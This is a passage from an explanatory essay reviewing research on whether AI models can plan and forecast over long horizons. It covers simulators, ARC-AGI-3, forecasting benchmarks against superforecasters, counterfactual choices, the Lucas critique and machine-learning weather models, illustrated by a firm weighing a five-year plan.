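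Liu and colleagues call one version of their method training-free because the agent itself gets no training, but its simulator had learned from expert demonstrations and from attempts by a partly trained agent. With this simulator, an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B completed 58 of 140 household tasks, compared with 27 for a standard method that alternates reasoning with action. Of the 31 additional tasks, 27 only required the agent to find objects and put them somewhere. On tasks that also involved cleaning, heating, cooling or examining something, successes rose only from 12 to 16.

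In the trained version, the agent first imitated experts and then went through reinforcement learning in the real task environment. Its reward was

task reward − cost of each imagined step − fixed cost per turn,

so it learned to imagine further ahead only when this helped enough to be worth the cost. It completed 124 of the 140 tasks. Without the reinforcement learning it completed 100, just one more than an agent that had imitated experts and never used a simulator. This is strong evidence that practice taught the agent to use foresight well, though the extra training probably improved its other skills too.

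When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps an agent simulated ahead, success peaked at three steps and then declined as the simulator's predictions got worse. An agent that chose the number itself did better and used less computation.

In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with 2 billion parameters to generate its own predictions instead of using a separate simulator. Before acting, the model writes a prediction of what will happen, a few keywords for the milestones ahead, and an estimate of its chance of success. This estimate works like a value function written as text.

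Zhang and colleagues had first tried to teach this at the end of training, using examples in the right format. The model learned to write forecasts that looked plausible but had little to do with what happened next, a problem they call the format-capability gap. It would be easy to miss in a business plan, where a fluent paragraph about how rivals will react can read the same whether or not the model can predict their reactions.

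Their solution has three stages:

1. In a late phase of pretraining, the model reads an enormous number of recorded attempts at tasks. At random points, the researchers insert a summary of what happened later in the same attempt, with another model's estimate of the chance of success.
2. A smaller set of examples teaches it to write such forecasts in a fixed format.
3. In reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for correct final answers, for keywords that match what later happens, and for honest estimates of success.

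The reward for the estimate *q* is

I − (q − I)²

where *I* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that gives itself an 80% chance gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. For any given chance of success, it earns the most on average by stating that chance truthfully. The training also rewards steps at which the estimate is high, so the model gets some feedback before the final answer is in.

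On questions that require looking things up in Wikipedia, the finished model averaged 50.6%, compared with 46.1% for a model with ordinary training at every stage, including reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the figures were 29.5% and 28.0%. These gains are modest for a lot of extra work. The special pretraining alone did not produce them, since a model that had it but wrote no forecasts scored 45.2% on the Wikipedia questions.

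Both methods therefore relied on outcome feedback about whether a household task was completed or a final answer was correct. The developers could get plenty of it because each attempt was short and they could repeat it as often as they liked.

### What a few long examples add

Men and colleagues used their crafting game to test whether practice on short tasks is enough for a model to put together a long plan when it knows every step. They trained models on different mixtures of short tasks (one to five steps), medium tasks (six to eight) and long tasks (nine or more), and counted a task as solved if the model completed it at least once in eight tries.

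A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks, 0.83% of medium ones and no long ones. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples raised its success on medium tasks to 51.88%, but it still solved only 1.25% of long tasks. Adding all the medium examples raised that to 2.71%. With 5% of the long examples as well, it solved 11.46% of long tasks, and with half of them it solved 78.54%.

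These results give some support to Christiano's weaker claim, that a moderate amount of long-range data can help a lot. But the step from medium to long tasks took many more examples than the step from short to medium. The results were also uneven. The model with 5% of the long examples averaged 42% on medium tasks, while the model with no long examples averaged 88%. Men and colleagues' account of how long examples help doesn't explain that drop.

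Reinforcement learning could not always make up for missing examples either. Men and colleagues found that its single reward at the end gave inconsistent guidance when plans were long and the earlier training data was poor. Training the model by having a better model score each word of its output worked in a wider range of cases, but the better model must already be able to plan well.

These models were trained only on data from the game. A large language model has been trained on many plans of different lengths, so it might need far fewer examples to make the same advance. The experiment shows that a model can learn the individual steps without being able to combine them, but it doesn't measure how much training on general text would help.

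### Writing a program and searching it

A language model can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving the planning to a search algorithm. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program for each of ten games, four of which they had invented for the study. The method has four steps:

1. The system plays five complete games with random moves and records them.
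2. Gemini reads the rules in English, along with the recorded games, and writes Python code that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move, and determines when the game ends and who has won.
3. The recorded moves serve as tests. If the program gets one wrong, Gemini sees the error and revises the code.
4. During a match, a tree search tries 1,000 continuations in the program before each move. It judges most new positions by playing random moves from there to the end of the game.

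This system did at least as well as Gemini did when choosing moves by itself in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it won consistently and played about as well as the same search using the true rules. It struggled with the complicated scoring of gin rummy, where the program got only about three quarters of test moves right. The system still beat Gemini, which often forfeited by failing to give a legal move in time.

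The system played well without any training on the results of these games, which is a success for planning. Unlike MuZero, it mostly worked without a value function, because it could quickly play a simple game to the end many times. But Gemini was not a strong opponent, and random play predicts the winner of a long, complicated game much less reliably. A later paper, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), notes that a code world model lets search produce strong play immediately, provided its rules are correct.

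That condition is harder to check than it looks. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule based on the players' remaining pieces. The rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of those between competent players. A program that modeled the game without this rule could pass every test drawn from random play, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet a player using it won only 40.4% of games against an opponent with the true rules, when an equal player would have won about half.

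If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that a test of *N* games misses it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

A test of five games would miss this rule 88% of the time, and a test of 100 games would miss it about 8% of the time. Aguilar Martín estimates the danger of trusting the program by multiplying the chance of missing the rule by the harm of leaving it out. Aguilar Martín also found that models from the GPT-5 family turned rules they were given into code but did not infer the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it.

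A rival's price war is the same kind of rule, because it rarely appears in ordinary records but a firm that cuts its prices aggressively is quite likely to provoke one. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner was enough to expose the error. The scanner firm would similarly need a record of a similar firm that had tried the price plan.

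### ARC-AGI-3 and unknown rules

Markets don't come with rules that a model can turn into code, as board games do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test that is closer to markets in this respect, using turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to work out what each action does and how to win, then plan a series of actions that wins. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

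In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported 58% on the 25 public games with an agent built on GPT-5.5. The agent tries some actions and writes a program that describes how the game seems to work. It checks that the program reproduces everything seen so far, and simplifies the code where it can. Then it uses the program to find a plan and carries it out one action at a time. As soon as the real screen differs from the predicted one, it stops and corrects the program. The agent in *PRO-LONG* (2026) similarly checks its own simulator by replaying logged actions.

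Strong models don't always need such a strict procedure. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents that had to maintain a program with agents that only had to describe the game in text. With GPT-5.5, the text version did better than the version with an unchecked program. The version that checked its program against past observations always came first, though sometimes narrowly. Using a stronger model often made more difference than changing the method.

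With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, the text version completed every public level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. However, all the agents could run code, so even the text version could write small scripts. The model also came out after the public games, so it may have learned something about them in training.

Hand-built tools can make a model perform worse. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test, gave first place in a mid-year contest to an agent that used an open model with 27 billion parameters and wrote and ran its own code as it played. The agent's developers found that the model did worse when they gave it hand-built tools.

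Memory also mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work the game out again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so the standard setup removed information they had learned to use.

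ARC Prize now reports results for both the standard and the adapted setup. On games that are not public, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

GPT-6 Astra planned largely in shorthand it invented for each game. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own simulators and search programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by exhaustive trial and error.

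Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", so it didn't need long private reasoning before each move. The setting doesn't stop a model from planning in the notes it writes as it plays, though, and training may have made more of its judgement automatic.

We know little about how Astra was trained. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't tell us how much it practised on puzzles, writing simulators or long tasks. Astra can clearly work out unfamiliar rules and plan with them, but we can't conclude from this that the skill arises without practice on something similar.

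The games also have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people playing ARC-AGI-3, notes that players can work out many rules from visible changes near where they act. It suggests that future versions could require longer plans.

### Can short tasks teach foresight?

Using foresight well seems to be a skill that models learn. Most of the models Qian and colleagues tested gained nothing from perfect predictions. Liu and colleagues found that a simulator helped an untrained agent mainly on simple tasks, and hardly helped an agent that had imitated experts until that agent went through reinforcement learning. But developers may not have to teach the skill separately for every task. GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked simulators for games it had never seen, which suggests that a general habit of planning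 carries over to new problems.

Short tasks are probably enough to teach much of that habit. A model can learn on a puzzle to simulate several options, notice when a prediction was wrong and stop planning when more planning no longer helps. None of this depends on whether the result arrives in a minute or in five years. Men and colleagues' results suggest that a model may still fail to put together a plan longer than any it has practised. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle whether it would, because its difficult games took Rodionov's agent up to about two days, well under the one-week upper limit Shah gave for training tasks in 2026.

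Practice on short tasks doesn't supply knowledge of the distant future. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can collect whatever observations it needs to correct its program, often within a few moves, but a model advising the scanner firm would have to wait years for some of its observations.

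## Whether models of human affairs can be checked against events

Some of those observations eventually become available. Six months after receiving a five-year plan, the scanner firm's board can compare the plan's first predictions about orders and rivals with what happened, and after two years it can compare many more. Once the outcome of a forecast is known, developers can also use the forecast to train a model.

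### Training on questions with known answers

Developers don't have to wait for the events, because a language model's knowledge ends on a certain date and anything later is still in the future for the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

1. A program takes the news up to a cutoff date and writes a yes-or-no question about an event in the following days or weeks.
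2. The model reads only news from before the cutoff, reasons about the question and gives a probability. It does this four times.
3. A second language model reads later news and decides whether the event happened.
4. Each forecast earns a score, and training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

If *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

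y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Suppose the four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and the event happens. Their scores are −0.11, −0.36, −0.69 and −1.20. The average is −0.59, so training favours the first two. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen scores −4.6. Like the reward in *Internalizing the Future*, this score favours honest estimates.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 such questions and tested it on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Training reduced the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

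In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with open answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets half of them right, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models.

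A model can also be trained on the same event more than once. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search the news and forecast each event on several earlier dates, then scored every forecast against the event's outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The share of test forecasts that put the highest probability on the right outcome rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and training on several dates per event worked better than training on one. The scanner firm could likewise forecast a price war every quarter and score each forecast, but it would still learn about only one price war.

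The method is harder to use for five-year forecasts. The model's training data would have to exclude the last five years, because telling a model to ignore what it learned about them isn't enough. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to act as if they didn't know an outcome. Developers could train a model only on old text and ask it about the five years that followed. But there have been only about 15 separate five-year periods since 1950, and all the questions from one period are affected by the same recessions and wars.

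### The record against expert forecasters

Language models have caught up quickly with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two. In October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

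Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same live questions. Its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), far too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of this skill may come from copying. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined opinion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a system can match the crowd by looking up the crowd's forecast. In August 2026, Dominus (*The Copier Line*) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received. Of those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. Prices are hard for anyone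 to beat, so this doesn't show that the systems lack judgement. But the scanner firm has no market price to copy when it asks what its largest rival will do.

### Forecasts more than a few months ahead

ForecastBench (2025) uses eight horizons for some forecasts, from seven days to ten years. The test began in 2024, so nobody can score its three-year forecasts before 2027 or its ten-year forecasts before 2034. The claims of parity are therefore based on much shorter horizons than the firm's five years.

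On short-horizon questions, AI systems seem to have an advantage over markets when the event is still some way off. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several models beat market prices at the longer lead times it tested, while market prices were more accurate in the last hours, when they reflected breaking news faster. The models' advantage at longer lead times is mildly encouraging for planning, which needs judgement more than fast news. But market prices may be a poor standard for distant events, since traders have little reason to tie up money for years. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested this with language models as traders. Prices became less accurate when the horizon grew from four days to two years, even though the traders had the same information.

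Simulated worlds allow much longer tests. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models a written report on a game in progress and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from that point to find the true probabilities. In Freeciv, a strategy game with five competing civilisations, the average error in forecasts of quantities was more than twice as large at 150 turns ahead as at 30. No model did as well as a simple rule that assumed the game would change as other games had.

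The models also consistently set their upper estimates too low. At 150 turns, the outcome should have exceeded each model's upper estimate at most 25% of the time, but on average it did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. They mostly ran the models with as little reasoning as possible, so longer reasoning might help. A simple correction based on other games would also help, but the firm doesn't have 1,000 other histories of its market on which to base one.

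In 2022, superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about risks such as AI and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialist knowledge therefore gave no clear advantage over roughly three years.

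One well-known forecast covers the same five years as the firm's plan. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop until 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. This is a single case, and people remember it partly because it did so well. Still, it suggests that how far ahead a forecaster looks matters less than what they predict. The firm may be able to predict what scanners will cost to build in year five but not who will sell them.

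### The plan the firm doesn't choose

A forecast says what will happen. To choose between plans, the firm has to know what would happen under each, including the one it then rejects. Statisticians write *Y*(price) for the firm's profit under the price plan and *Y*(product) for its profit under the product plan. The value of choosing the price plan is

Y(price) − Y(product)

If the firm chooses the price plan, it learns the first number after five years and never learns the second. The outcome of the action not taken never appears in any data, which *Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives as a reason language models struggle with such questions.

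A model can forecast perfectly and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose, in a made-up example, that records cover 200 firms, and rich firms are more likely to cut their prices because they can afford to.

| | Rich firms that succeeded | Poor firms that succeeded | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52% |
| Held prices | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38% |

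If a model's only information about a firm is whether it cut its prices, the model will score best by forecasting a 52% chance of success for firms that did and 38% for firms that didn't. Both forecasts are right, but if wealth is the only other difference between the groups, a price cut lowers every firm's chance of success by ten percentage points. Training on outcomes would not correct the bad advice to cut prices, because the forecasts that suggest it already score as well as possible.

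One possible remedy, described in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), is to ask about many background conditions at once. In the table, comparing rich firms with rich firms and poor with poor reveals the harm. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if an important condition is missing. For example, if nobody recorded how much cash the firms had, the model can't separate the effect of the cut from the effect of wealth.

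The firm is also more likely to discover some of its model's mistakes than others. If the model overrates the price plan, the firm carries out the plan and eventually discovers the mistake, but if the model underrates the product plan, the firm rejects it and probably never finds out. A firm that learns only from the plans it chooses can therefore keep underrating good plans for decades.

### What experiments can supply

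A randomised trial solves part of this problem. The firm could pick 20 of its 40 sales regions by lottery and cut prices only there. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so the difference in sales is a fair estimate of the cut's effect. But a one-year trial measures only the effect over that year. A rival might also ignore a cut in 20 regions but fight one in all 40. Or it might respond to the trial in every region at once, which would spoil the comparison.

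Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a firm's prospects determines what happens to it, can measure longer-run effects. Suppose a clerical backlog delayed approval of a new scanner by a year in one country but not in a similar neighbouring one. Comparing sales in the two countries would show what a year's head start is worth. If the delay happened 15 years ago, the long-run results are already available. But a case that resembles the firm's decision is hard to find, and the delay may have had other effects too.

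A model that could predict the results of trials could also estimate the effects of actions nobody had tried. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested this by having language models play the participants in two field experiments that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Models without training on data from the trial were wrong about vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and direction. The study concludes that models trained on quantitative data can reproduce outcomes without learning how an intervention changes them.

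A model can forecast outcomes closely and still miss the effect of an action. If 48% of people get vaccinated without a campaign and 52% with one, a model that predicts 50% for both groups is off by only two points each time but misses the campaign's entire four-point effect. Similarly, the scanner firm's model could forecast sales well under current prices but fail to predict how a price change would affect them.

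Language models can make real trials more informative. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's predictions to account for differences between participants, and its method keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The evidence of the intervention's effect still comes from the trial, but if the predictions explained half of the variation in outcomes, the trial could reach the same precision with about half as many participants.

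Real data seldom show how the same system would have responded to a different choice, so *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses simulators, where researchers can run both choices. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, models read a report on a simulated epidemic and forecast infections after vaccination of 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when forecasting the epidemic without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

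In their Freeciv test, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about the game's future and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved the forecast in the right direction about nine times in ten, but they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their accuracy did not improve on average. A choice between two plans often depends on the size of their effects. Everyone at the scanner firm knows that a price cut will bring in orders and reduce the profit on each one, but the decision depends on how large each effect is.

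### When rivals respond to the plan

A model can also go wrong because people change their behaviour in response to a plan. Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data depend on what people expected at the time. A new policy changes those expectations, so the old pattern may no longer hold when a planner tries to use it.

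His main target was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In data from the 1950s and 1960s, higher inflation usually came with lower unemployment, so it seemed that governments could accept more of one to get less of the other. Once people came to expect high inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

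Suppose the scanner firm's records show 50 price cuts, of which its largest rival matched ten. Most were month-long clearance sales, which the rival could ignore without losing much. The price plan calls for a two-year cut. A model trained on the records would estimate a 20% chance that the rival matches it, but the rival now has much more to lose. Data on another thousand clearance sales would make that estimate more precise but would not show how the rival responds to a two-year cut.

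Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's goals and the limits on what they can do. The firm could estimate its rival's costs, cash and contracts, and work out the rival's best response. A rival that is nearly bankrupt can't sustain a long price war, whatever it expects. But the rival's response also depends on how far ahead it thinks and what it believes about the firm, and both may be hard to infer from records of its past behaviour.

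Entrants in forecasting contests rarely change the events they forecast, but a firm that acts on its forecast does. A good record in such contests is therefore weaker evidence about planning than it seems.

### Short steps and long forecasts in weather

Weather is the best-measured case of a model that learns from short steps and predicts much further ahead. *GraphCast* (2022) presents a Google DeepMind model that competes with conventional physics-based forecasts. The model takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its developers trained it first on single steps and then on chains of up to 12 steps, which cover three days.

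GraphCast shows that long-range skill can come from short-range training when the underlying process stays the same. It also had excellent data. The version used to study the limits of prediction was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, about 54,000 six-hour steps that each cover the whole planet. Quarterly business data for the same years would cover only 148 time steps.

A weather model trained to minimize average squared error tends to blur uncertain forecasts. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, a blurred forecast shows weak rain over both areas. A market model trained the same way might predict that a rival will match half of a price cut, when the rival will actually match all of it or none.

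Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting specific weather at about two weeks. A 1966 study found that errors doubled every five days in an early model. At that rate, an error grows sevenfold in two weeks, and halving the initial error extends the forecast by only five days. Edward Lorenz then argued that errors in the smallest features grow fastest, so each further improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less.

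Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from the recorded weather on a given day, compared its forecast with what happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. For 732 starting times in 2020, the changes cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of one standard measure of air pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33.

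But Vonich and Hakim already knew the weather they were trying to predict. They showed that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from certain starting conditions, but nobody knows how to find those conditions in advance. Their changes to the starting conditions also suited GraphCast in particular. When they gave the same conditions to another weather model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement never exceeded 21%.

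In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit to past weather doesn't show whether the starting data or the model was wrong. They came closer to telling the two apart by accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, which narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%.

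The scanner firm would have the same trouble learning from a failed forecast. If a price war breaks out in year two, perhaps the rival had more cash than the firm thought, or perhaps the model misjudged how rivals with little cash behave. Correcting either error would make the model fit the past, but the two corrections could lead to opposite advice about the next price cut. If the firm could find another market that was similar enough, it could test both corrections there, as Vonich and Hakim did with another model.

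Society is in most ways harder to predict than weather. The physical laws that govern the atmosphere don't change from year to year, and forecasts don't affect the weather. Weather services take measurements all over the world several times a day, while a rival's intentions stay secret. A service that issues a ten-day forecast every morning can check 365 forecasts a year, each ten days after it was issued. Meteorologists also only have to predict the weather, not choose it, so they don't need to know what would have happened otherwise.

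In other ways society is easier to predict. Hospitals set budgets once a year, people who will be 70 in year five are already 65, and laws usually take effect on a known date. People can also make the future more predictable by making commitments. If the scanner firm signs five-year service contracts, it will know a good part of its year-five income in advance, even if it can't predict what its rivals will do.
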